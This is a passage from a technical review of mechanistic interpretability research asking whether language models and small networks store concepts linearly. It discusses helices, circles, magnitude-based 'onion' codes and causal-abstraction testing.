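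Both sides agree about the geometry, so the dispute is partly about words, but it also concerns what later layers have to compute. Adding two days is a rotation by about 103 degrees, which a single linear map can perform for all seven days. If the number of days varies between prompts, the network needs a different rotation for each number, and a fixed linear map of the day and the duration can't provide it. A network could therefore store both linearly and still need a non-linear step to add them.

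The claim that a curve lies in a linear subspace is also weak unless it gives the number of dimensions. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, so finding the weekdays in a subspace is informative only if the subspace has fewer dimensions, such as two.

### Numbers on a helix

Addition gives a network a reason to use circles even where a straight line would seem to be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the numbers' activation vectors rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99, but other components repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

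$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top,$$

with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$ and a fitted matrix $C$. With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while moving along a line. With four, the circles share the line.

They tested the formula by running the model on one sum and replacing the first number's activation vector with the fitted vector for another number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the new number's actual activation vector. Circles without the line gave 6.83, the first nine principal components 6.13, and a polynomial 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which suggests the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. The formula did less well on other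 tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it gave 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the principal components, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
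3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a + b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

In the sum 27 + 58, for example, 27 is at 252 degrees on the circle with period 10 and 58 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, so the last digit is 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 208.8 degrees, and their sum of 306 degrees corresponds to 85. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on this circle but 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, which therefore corrects minor errors. All four periods divide 100, however, so 85 and 185 are at the same point on every circle. The model needs the line or some other information to tell them apart.

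Adding the two activation vectors doesn't add the angles. On the circle with period 10, the sum of the vectors for 7 and 8 points to 7.5, their average. The third step therefore has to be non-linear, for example by using

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark think GPT-J uses identities like this one, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication inside the model, so the calculation itself isn't well established. Its inputs and result are fairly well established. Copying in the outputs of 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of copying in all of them, and 11 of the 28 MLPs were enough for 95%. At some layers, the nine-term helix for $a + b$ also described the last token's activation vector better than 27 principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a smaller effect than in the other models.

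If numbers were represented on a straight line, the third step would be unnecessary, because adding the vectors for 27 and 58 would give the vector for 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles anyway because their straight-line representations of numbers are too noisy to give exact answers, and preliminary tests on GPT-J support this.

### One circle per digit?

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, instead describe a code with a separate circle for each decimal digit. They first found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had gotten one digit wrong. A model that stored only a noisy magnitude would more often be off by 1 or 2.

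They then fitted a circular probe to each digit and tested the probes on numbers left out of training. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in other bases were typically at most 20% accurate, and reading the whole number from one large circle gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

The two accounts differ on the tens digit. If the digit has its own circle, 20 and 29 share a point, and 30 is 36 degrees away. On a smooth circle with period 100, 29 and 30 are only 3.6 degrees apart. The probes can't easily distinguish these codes, because a linear map can rotate the smooth circle until every number from 20 to 29 rounds to a tens digit of 2. With the smooth code, though, a little noise near a boundary could change the decoded tens digit, so errors should be concentrated on numbers that end in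 0 or 9. Looking for that pattern would be a good test.

The intervention by Levy and Geva doesn't settle the question either. They reversed the part of the activation vector on one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. For the tens digit, this would turn 375 into 325, but half a turn of the smooth circle with period 100 predicts the same change. The output was exactly right for 15% of hundreds digits, 10% of tens digits and 15% of units digits, and close in about half of all cases. A linear intervention succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the output, but with a success rate of 10–15%, the model may also encode numbers in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

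Even when a feature lies on a curve, some tasks may use other representations of it, so a curve in the activations doesn't show that every computation follows the curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two or three numbers largely through linear representations, even though its numbers also lie on a curve. By contrast, in a circuit for counting characters in a line of text, attention heads do manipulate a curve.

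### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a vector can move the activations away from those the model normally produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activation vectors for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities.

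They then moved the activation vector from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The "energy" in the table measures how far the outputs deviated from the curve of normal outputs, so lower is better. The correlations are between the distances separating answers in the activations and the distances separating them along the curve of outputs.

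| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Energy, along curve | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one day to the next, whereas along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. The paths they found matched the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, but only 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

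These results are strong evidence that the shape matters for intermediate edits. They reveal little about replacing one day with another, because both methods begin and end at the same two activation vectors. They also don't show that later layers read the curve non-linearly, because straight-line steering can do worse even with a linear readout. Suppose that, for the weekday circle in the earlier table, each day's logit is five times the projection of the activation vector onto that day's direction. Halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday together receive 97% of the probability. Halfway along the straight line, they receive only 58%, because the activation vector has shrunk to a length of 0.22.

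### A case where addition may fail

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge to linearity in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution, so its activations had to encode an estimate of the mean and the spread. They call this estimate the model's belief.

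The activation vectors formed one curve when the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the spread was fixed, and another when the spread varied and the mean was fixed. Linear probes could still identify which of nine means a vector belonged to, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked less well on pairs further along the curve. The best direction for reading the mean changes with the mean, so high accuracy for a set of probes doesn't show that the concept has a single direction.

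Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 also widened the predicted spread, while steering along the curve kept it much closer to 100. A method that interpolated between the linear probes worked as well, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Sarfati and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the surface for all combinations of mean and spread by adding the two curves. If mean and spread are separate features, they violate additive encoding, unlike a single circle. A defender of linearity could say that they form one irreducible feature with a curved surface. Features would then still add, but this merges two quantities that most people would list separately. The experiment covers one artificial task, so it is too early to say how often this happens.

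### The night sky as a sphere

Irreducible features can also have more than two dimensions. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They used 25 prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to" and fitted a linear map from the top eight principal components to the object's position on a sphere. They predicted each object's position using a map fitted to the other objects.

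In six of the models, the best layers explained up to 65–85% of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give an error of about 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The paper also considered a flat star chart, on which objects at opposite edges are far apart although they are neighbours in the sky. The coordinate that jumps at the edge contributed nothing to the distances between activation vectors, which is good evidence against the flat chart.

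There is no evidence yet that the models use the sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich made no interventions. With more general prompts, such as ones about an object's age, the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, barely showed the sphere but could place over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for coordinates, so it must get them from something other than the sphere.

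### What sparse autoencoders do with curves

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. It captures the curve if the same small group of dictionary entries spans the curve and is active everywhere along it. It shatters the curve if different entries cover different stretches. It dilutes the curve if many overlapping groups of entries cover it redundantly.

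The weekday circle shows why sparse autoencoders have trouble capturing features with several dimensions. Strengths in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover a plane, for example at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. To reach a point at 60 degrees, it has to use two of them at strength 1, for a total of 2. With a separate direction for each day, it could represent any day with a total strength of only 1. The penalty on strengths therefore favours seven directions over three, even though the circle has only two dimensions.

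Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four entries at once. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer, and became diluted when it could use many more. They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Rebuilding a curve from that layer took far more entries than the curve had dimensions, which is a case of dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some entries that responded every ten years and others that indicated the decade, which resembles the digit code of Levy and Geva.

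Mackey and colleagues found a similar result in their small network that uses two circles to do addition. Their sparse autoencoder used 22 of its 28 entries to tile the circles, which occupy only four dimensions.

Since the pieces together preserve the shape, a researcher may be able to reassemble them. Engels and colleagues did so by grouping entries that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate colours, days and temperature. Entries for distant parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions. Looking at which entries are active together and which exclude each other worked better. This method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it unreliable because many entries respond to several things.

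Another option is to build groups into the autoencoder from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which replace single directions with small blocks of directions and limit how many blocks can be active at once. The length of a block's contribution gives the strength of the concept, and its position within the block gives the value. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) notes that a whole colour circle can then activate as one unit. But training may not put the whole circle in one block, even if it would fit. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) cites experiments by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which a single artificial factor still split across several blocks, and proposes guiding the training with information about the concepts. This would help with known concepts, but it gives up some of the autoencoder's main advantage, that nobody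 has to say in advance what to look for.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) define concepts as dense clusters of activation vectors rather than as directions. In the median case, their method left more than half of the tokens unassigned. They used it to compare layers and models, but did not test whether the clusters are curved or whether the models use them.

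## Concepts stored by magnitude instead of direction

A linear function can recover the coordinates of a feature that lies on a curve, such as the circle of weekdays. In a magnitude code, the size of a component represents the concept, and a linear function may be unable to recover it. The bank balance that stored an amount of money as 3 or −3 was invented, but researchers have analysed two trained networks with magnitude codes, one that memorises lists and one that an AI safety organisation published as a puzzle.

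### A network that repeats a list

A recurrent network reads a sequence token by token and stores all its information about earlier tokens in one activation vector, called its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat lists of one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. After an end marker, the network had to output the list in order, receiving each output back as its next input. The state at the marker therefore had to contain all the network's information about the list.

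The networks were gated recurrent units, which have a gate $z$ between 0 and 1 for every entry of the state $h$:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A gate at 0 keeps the old value of its entry, and a gate at 1 overwrites it. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 entries. The networks with 48 entries repeated 95% of new lists without a mistake, those with 64 entries 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

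### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that each place in the list has its own linear subspace of the state. To test this, the researchers learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one place. For about half of the places, they then replaced the values in the assigned dimensions with values from the state for another list, and checked whether the network output exactly the expected mixture of the two lists. The replacement worked well only in networks whose state had 512 or more entries.

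The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, each in its own subspace. Pairs are useful to a network that receives its own outputs as input, because after producing "d" it can look for a stored pair that begins with "d". This hypothesis explained the networks with 256 entries and about half of the cases at 128, but it did not explain the two smallest sizes.

The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. In a network with 1,024 entries, the gates closed sharply and at different times, so each token ended up in different entries. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token was stored in the same entries at a smaller scale than the one before. For example, if the gates for three tokens are 1, 0.29 and 0.10, and the new content depends only on the current token, the tokens have weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and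 0.10 in the final state, each about 0.4 times the one before.

On this hypothesis, the direction of a token's contribution identifies the symbol and its size identifies the place. The researchers tested it by learning a vector $E$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each place $j$, and replacing one token with another by

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b,$$

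where $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are also learned. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the right list.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per place | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One scale per place | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

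The 1% and 87% success rates at size 64 are comparable because both interventions changed one token at a time. Small network size is also unlikely to explain the linear method's failure. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding their outputs back, intervening on the subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time, while the magnitude intervention worked only 41% of the time.

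In a control, fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 reduced accuracy to 21%, which shows that the learned pattern of scales matters. The control doesn't completely remove the dependence on place, because the scale still changes by exactly 1 from each place to the next.

The magnitude intervention also works on the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can imitate sharply closing gates because it scales each entry of the state separately. A high score on this intervention is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a magnitude code. The case for such a code in the small networks also depends on the gates and on the failure of both linear alternatives.

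### Removing one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues call these codes onion representations because the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They built a simplified model in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one, and all five trained copies solved the task perfectly.

Take three symbols with the vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The list B, A, C becomes

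$$1 \cdot B + 0.4 \cdot A + 0.16 \cdot C = (0.4,\ 1,\ 0.16).$$

The decoder outputs the symbol with the largest entry and then subtracts that symbol at the current scale.

| Step | State | Largest entry | Output | What the decoder subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1, 0.16) | second | B | 1 × B |
| 2 | (0.4, 0, 0.16) | first | A | 0.4 × A |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.16) | third | C | 0.16 × C |

The method also handles repeated symbols. The list B, A, B gives (0.4, 1.16, 0). After the first step, 0.16 of B is left, less than A's 0.4, so the decoder outputs A next and B last. An intervention can change the second token of B, A, C to C by adding 0.4 × (C − A). The state becomes (0, 1, 0.56), which decodes to B, C, C.

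A linear function with a threshold can detect whether the first token is A, because the first entry is then at least 1 and is otherwise at most 0.56. No such function can detect whether the second token is A. Suppose a linear function gives weight $w_A$ to A and $w_B$ to B, and compare lists that have the same third token. The function has to score A, A higher than A, B, which requires $w_A > w_B$. It also has to score B, A higher than A, B. Because the first place counts 2.5 times as much as the second, this requires $w_B > w_A$, which contradicts the first condition.

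The probes failed as this example predicts. For networks with 64 entries, a linear probe trained to read the whole list at once reached 1% accuracy, and an MLP probe reached only 4%. A fresh recurrent decoder reached 98% with its own outputs fed back in, but only 25% without them. A probe that subtracts one scaled token after another, as in the table, reached 97%. In networks of the same size trained without feedback, the linear probe reached 89% and the MLP probe 95%.

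An MLP probe can score 4% on information that is almost entirely present, so it is not a reliable test of whether information is there, though researchers often treat it as one. In the simplified code with nine places, the total amount of A in the state can take 512 values. As the amount rises through them, the answer to "is the ninth token A?" changes at every step, 511 times in all. An MLP with one hidden layer needs a great many neurons to follow that pattern. A deep enough network could carry out the nine subtractions in successive layers, so Csordás and colleagues' statement that a decoder without feedback can't read an onion representation is too strong as a general claim.

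Feedback also lets a recurrent network read this code with fewer neurons than the digit-packing code described earlier. Unpacking the digit-packing code within a layer or two takes many neurons, while a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step and needs only one token at a time.

### Which versions of the hypothesis it refutes

Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Whether it counts as one depends on which of the earlier properties we require a linear feature to have.

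The tokens' contributions are additive. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the code as a sum of vectors whose direction stores the symbol and whose order of magnitude stores the place. The intervention also relies on additivity, because it replaces a given token in a given place by adding the same vector, whatever the rest of the list contains. Its 87% success rate is therefore fairly good evidence for additive encoding.

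However, the code does not meet the scaling condition in Olah's definition. Scaling a feature's contribution should change only its intensity, but multiplying "A in first place" by 0.4 turns it into "A in second place". Places after the first cannot be read linearly, so the code also fails the formation test of Lee and colleagues. Even the revised hypothesis of Engels and colleagues fits the code poorly, because the features for A in different places lie on a single line instead of in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

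A defender of linearity can treat the amounts of A, B and C as the features. The state in the example, with amounts of 0.4, 1 and 0.16, is then linear in every sense. This choice isn't arbitrary, because the decoder compares exactly these amounts to choose its next output. But the order of the list is then encoded in the digits of the amounts, much as in the packing code, so someone who listed the 30 amounts as the network's features would miss what the network was trained to remember.

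An onion representation is still easier to analyse than a code in which features neither add nor scale. Because the contributions add, a researcher can study each token separately and only has to keep track of the scales.

The real networks may also differ from the idealised onion. At a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, which is too small to register in a single 16-bit number near 1. Csordás and colleagues found that networks could still learn the code at this precision, possibly by spreading it over many entries. If those entries shrink at different rates, as the intervention allows, a token's direction also changes somewhat with its position.

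### How far the result extends

All this evidence comes from small networks of one design, trained on one task. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion representation suits a list the network reads back in forward or reverse order, but not a general memory in which any item is available at any time. They also found such representations only where it was hard to give each position in the list its own subspace.

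They attribute the magnitude code to a shortage of dimensions. With 30 symbols and nine places, a linear code has to distinguish 270 combinations (they say 300), while the onion needs only 30 directions. But the networks with 64 entries and no feedback fitted a linear code into the same space and repeated the lists perfectly. At that size, the magnitude code seems to depend on the feedback as much as on the lack of room. The networks without feedback struggled with the task only at 48 entries.

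Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in transformers, which have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, but they didn't test this. A transformer needs an onion less to remember a list, because its attention heads can read the vector for each earlier token. Newer recurrent designs, such as state-space models, can't do that, so they seem a more promising place to look for these codes.

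Layer normalisation would not rule out a magnitude code in a transformer, because it removes only the information in the length of the whole vector, and a magnitude code can use the size of one component relative to the others. For example, dividing (0.4, 1, 0.16) by its length gives about (0.37, 0.92, 0.15), which keeps the entries in the same order of size.

### A classifier that reads a concept from size

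BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) uses a network that labels short texts with eight yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the text mentions a food or a person. Seven of the concepts are linear after one of the network's layers. The task was to find the eighth, which was "mentions a country", and explain how the network represents it.

The layer has 64 neurons. One solver compared a linear probe with an MLP probe for every concept, using AUC. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both probes scored at least 0.995 for seven concepts, but for countries the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP probe scored 0.987.

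The solver then tried simpler explanations than an MLP. Texts that mention a country had shorter activation vectors on average, but length alone gave an AUC of only 0.79. A quadratic function of the main components gave 0.973, and most of its success came from a single axis close to the direction for "mentions a food" (cosine similarity 0.87). The squared projection onto the food direction alone predicted countries with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of this projection shows whether the text mentions a food, and its size is close to zero if the text mentions a country and larger if it doesn't.

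A second solver described the code as a plane in which direction from the centre encodes food and sentiment, and texts that mention a country lie near the centre. This solver also tested whether the network uses the code. Moving texts that don't mention a country towards the centre changed the network's answer about countries in 82% of cases, and moving texts that do mention one outwards changed it in 99%. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. When the solver replaced each text's position in the plane with the average position, accuracy for countries fell to 50%, so the rest of the layer held no other copy of the country information that the network could use.

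These results would be very important if ordinary training had produced the code, but that is doubtful. BlueDot does not explain how it trained the network. One solver assumed that the training was ordinary, while another suspected that BlueDot had deliberately made the concept hard for linear probes to find. The second guess is more plausible, because another participant trained a similar network on the same eight concepts and did not get the same result. That network used the standard objective with a restriction on three of the neurons, and a linear probe at the corresponding layer detected countries with an AUC of 0.9996. Developers can train networks so that linear probes miss a concept the network still uses. The puzzle is good evidence that probes can miss such a concept, but weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

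The first solver instead concluded that a network stores two concepts on one axis when it runs out of directions. But eight concepts fit easily in this network's 64 dimensions. Although 53 of the 64 neurons are inactive for nearly every text, according to the second solver's analysis, the remaining 11 would be enough to give each concept its own axis.

### The puzzle code in four numbers

An idealised version shows how this code relates to the earlier examples. Let $f$ be 1 if a text mentions a food and −1 if it doesn't, let $c$ be the same for a country, and suppose the layer holds the number

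$$t = 2f - fc.$$

| Food $f$ | Country $c$ | Product $fc$ | $t$ | Size of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

The sign of $t$ gives the food, and its size shows whether the text has a country. For texts with a country, $t$ is 1 or −1, and for texts without one it is 3 or −3, so no threshold on $t$ separates the two groups. If all four cases are equally common, both groups average 0 and ranking texts by $t$ gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, close to the real probe's 0.487.

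Adding a country to a text lowers $t$ by 2 if the text mentions a food and raises it by 2 if it doesn't. The country therefore makes no fixed contribution, unlike a token in the onion, and the code violates additive encoding for $f$ and $c$. Scaling also fails, since tripling $t$ changes the code for a text with a country into the code for a text without one.

The layer represents two other features linearly, $f$ and the product $fc$, because $t$ is a weighted sum of them. If another direction in the layer represents $f$ alone, a linear function can recover the product exactly, as $2f - t$. The product is 1 when food and country are both present or both absent, so it is an XOR with the labels reversed. The puzzle therefore resembles the Othello board, where the colour of a disc was non-linear but was determined by two linear features. In the real network, a third solver multiplied a projection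 of the activation vector by the sign for food, which raised accuracy for countries from 43% to 93%.

The first solver had ruled out this kind of explanation too quickly. The solver checked whether "country" matched an AND, OR or XOR of any two of the other seven concepts, found no match better than 51.2%, and concluded that all the non-linearity was in the geometry. But the check couldn't have found an explanation involving $fc$, because $fc$ isn't one of those seven concepts.

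The relabelling describes the geometry correctly, but one of the network's outputs is $c$ and none requires $fc$. In Othello, attention heads that followed "mine" and "yours" gave independent support for the new labels, and there is nothing similar here. A linear probe reads the country with 99% accuracy one layer earlier, so the network has already computed it. The linear form disappears for one layer and returns in the next, where a linear probe scores 96%. For that one layer, "the network stores this concept non-linearly" is the better description.

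Recovering the concept takes very little computation. Two ReLU neurons in the next layer give the size of $t$, and a linear function of their outputs gives the country:

$$|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t), \qquad c = 2 - |t|.$$

The real network does much the same in two dimensions. Each of its 16 most important neurons for this concept becomes active on the far side of a different line around the centre, and their combined activity approximates the distance from the centre.

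### The search in pretrained language models

Neither network is a language model trained on ordinary text. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. A causal variable is a quantity in an algorithm, such as the sum in an addition, that researchers can change inside the network with the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues counted multi-dimensional features, such as the circles of weekdays, as linear. Geiger also co-authored the recurrent-network study, and so was unlikely to overlook non-linear codes.

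Later work offers several candidates. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists the onion representation and newer studies of language models among the counterexamples to linearity. Two of these studies examined what the models use, as well as what a probe can find.

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation vector from that question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14 or 114. The intervention gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those with an extra 100, and never made the model name a month.

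But the researchers found each variable in a linear subspace, with 8 dimensions for weekdays and months and 16 for hours and plain addition. Before the MLP at layer 18, swapping the activations in these subspaces changed the month, weekday or hour, or the number to add to it, as predicted in more than 95% of cases. After that MLP, swapping the activations in the answer's subspace worked almost every time. Eight dimensions can hold any arrangement of seven weekdays, so these results reveal little about the shape of the code within the subspace, but they show that a linear operation can isolate the variable from the rest of the vector. The non-linearity is in the computation, an addition that involves 28 neurons of that MLP, rather than in how the variable is stored.

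The second candidate comes from Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They gave models short stories with dates, times or durations, and looked for the shape each concept forms. To test a shape, they fitted a linear projection into three dimensions so that distances between the projected activation vectors matched distances on the shape. Dates usually fitted a circle best, and durations a line with logarithmic spacing. When the question was about the season instead of the exact date, the dates formed clusters instead.

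Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in the subspace they had found lowered the accuracy of the answers, even when that subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This suggests that the model uses the information in these subspaces, though it doesn't show that the circle itself matters. A linear projection reveals all these shapes, so their coordinates can be read linearly. They describe the linear representation hypothesis as compatible with multi-dimensional shapes.

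Therefore, neither study is a counterexample in the sense used by Geiger and colleagues. The survey's list mixes features with several dimensions, non-linear computation and non-linear storage, and only the onion representation is clearly an example of non-linear storage.

Other candidates are harder to assess. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) copied representations of instructions between runs and found that the effects of different layers don't combine linearly, but each layer could still store the instruction along a direction. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a non-linear intervention on one behavioural feature worked better than linear ones in two models. This is some evidence that the feature is non-linear, but a more flexible intervention could do better even if the feature were linear.

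In Llama 3.2 1B, the curves for the mean and spread didn't combine by addition. That may make them the best candidate, but it doesn't make them a magnitude code, and Sarfati and colleagues call the curve for the mean a "feature field" that is linearly represented.

The absence of a clear case is only limited evidence that none exists. Csordás and colleagues pointed out that nearly all causal studies intervene on directions or linear subspaces, and such a study would have missed the onion. Unrestricted non-linear methods instead risk false positives. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from a competition to locate causal variables in language models, warns that very expressive methods can potentially locate any variable.

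Researchers could avoid both problems by testing for one specific code at a time, as Csordás and colleagues did. For magnitude codes, they could take known directions in a language model and check whether the squared projection onto each one predicts a second concept that linear probes miss. This test needs no new parameters beyond a threshold, and it would have found the country in BlueDot's network.

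## Testing non-linear representations by intervention

A very expressive search method can seem to find a variable that a network doesn't have. Researchers look for variables by testing whether the network carries out a particular algorithm. They change one variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The test needs a rule for translating activation vectors into the algorithm's variables, and researchers disagree about which rules to allow.

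### Swapping one variable

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is yes for (A, A) and (B, B) and for (A, B) and (C, D), but no for (A, A) and (B, C). Geiger and colleagues explain that psychologists have used the task to test abstract thought in infants and animals. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A network could reach the right answers in other ways, so high accuracy doesn't show that it uses this algorithm.

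A team led by Atticus Geiger introduced a method for testing this, called distributed alignment search. It has five steps:

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables, such as whether the left pair matches.
2. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy there.
3. Re-express the layer's activation vector with an alignment map, an invertible function that is supposed to put the variable into the chosen dimensions.
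4. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Replace the chosen dimensions of the base's re-expressed vector with those of the source, convert the result back into an ordinary activation vector, and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives for the base input when the variable takes its value from the source.

Suppose $l$ is 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and $r$ is the same for the right pair. A layer with two neurons stores them as $(h_1, h_2) = (0.6l - 0.8r,\ 0.8l + 0.6r)$, and later layers output yes if $l$ and $r$ have the same sign. Each neuron mixes $l$ and $r$, but a rotation recovers both values, with $l = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ and $r = -0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$.

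| | Left pair | Right pair | $(l, r)$ | Activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | matches | differs | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) | no |
| Source | differs | matches | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | no |
| Base with the source's $l$ | differs | differs | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −1.4) | yes |

The algorithm also predicts yes, because both pairs differ after the swap. The network can't have copied this output from the source, because its output for the source is no. If a researcher swaps the first neuron instead of $l$, the vector becomes (−1.4, 0.2). Then $l$ is −0.68 and $r$ is 1.24, so the network outputs no and the algorithm's prediction is wrong.

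Researchers don't know the right rotation beforehand, so they train the alignment map $\phi$ on many swaps while keeping the network's weights fixed. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_n \log p_\phi(y_n \mid \text{base}_n, \text{source}_n),$$

where $y_n$ is the output the algorithm predicts for swap $n$. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. Training therefore rewards any map that produces the outputs the researcher hopes to see, whether or not it finds a variable that the network uses.

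Geiger's team couldn't match the two equalities to sets of neurons in a network trained on hierarchical equality, but rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal both.

### Any network, any algorithm

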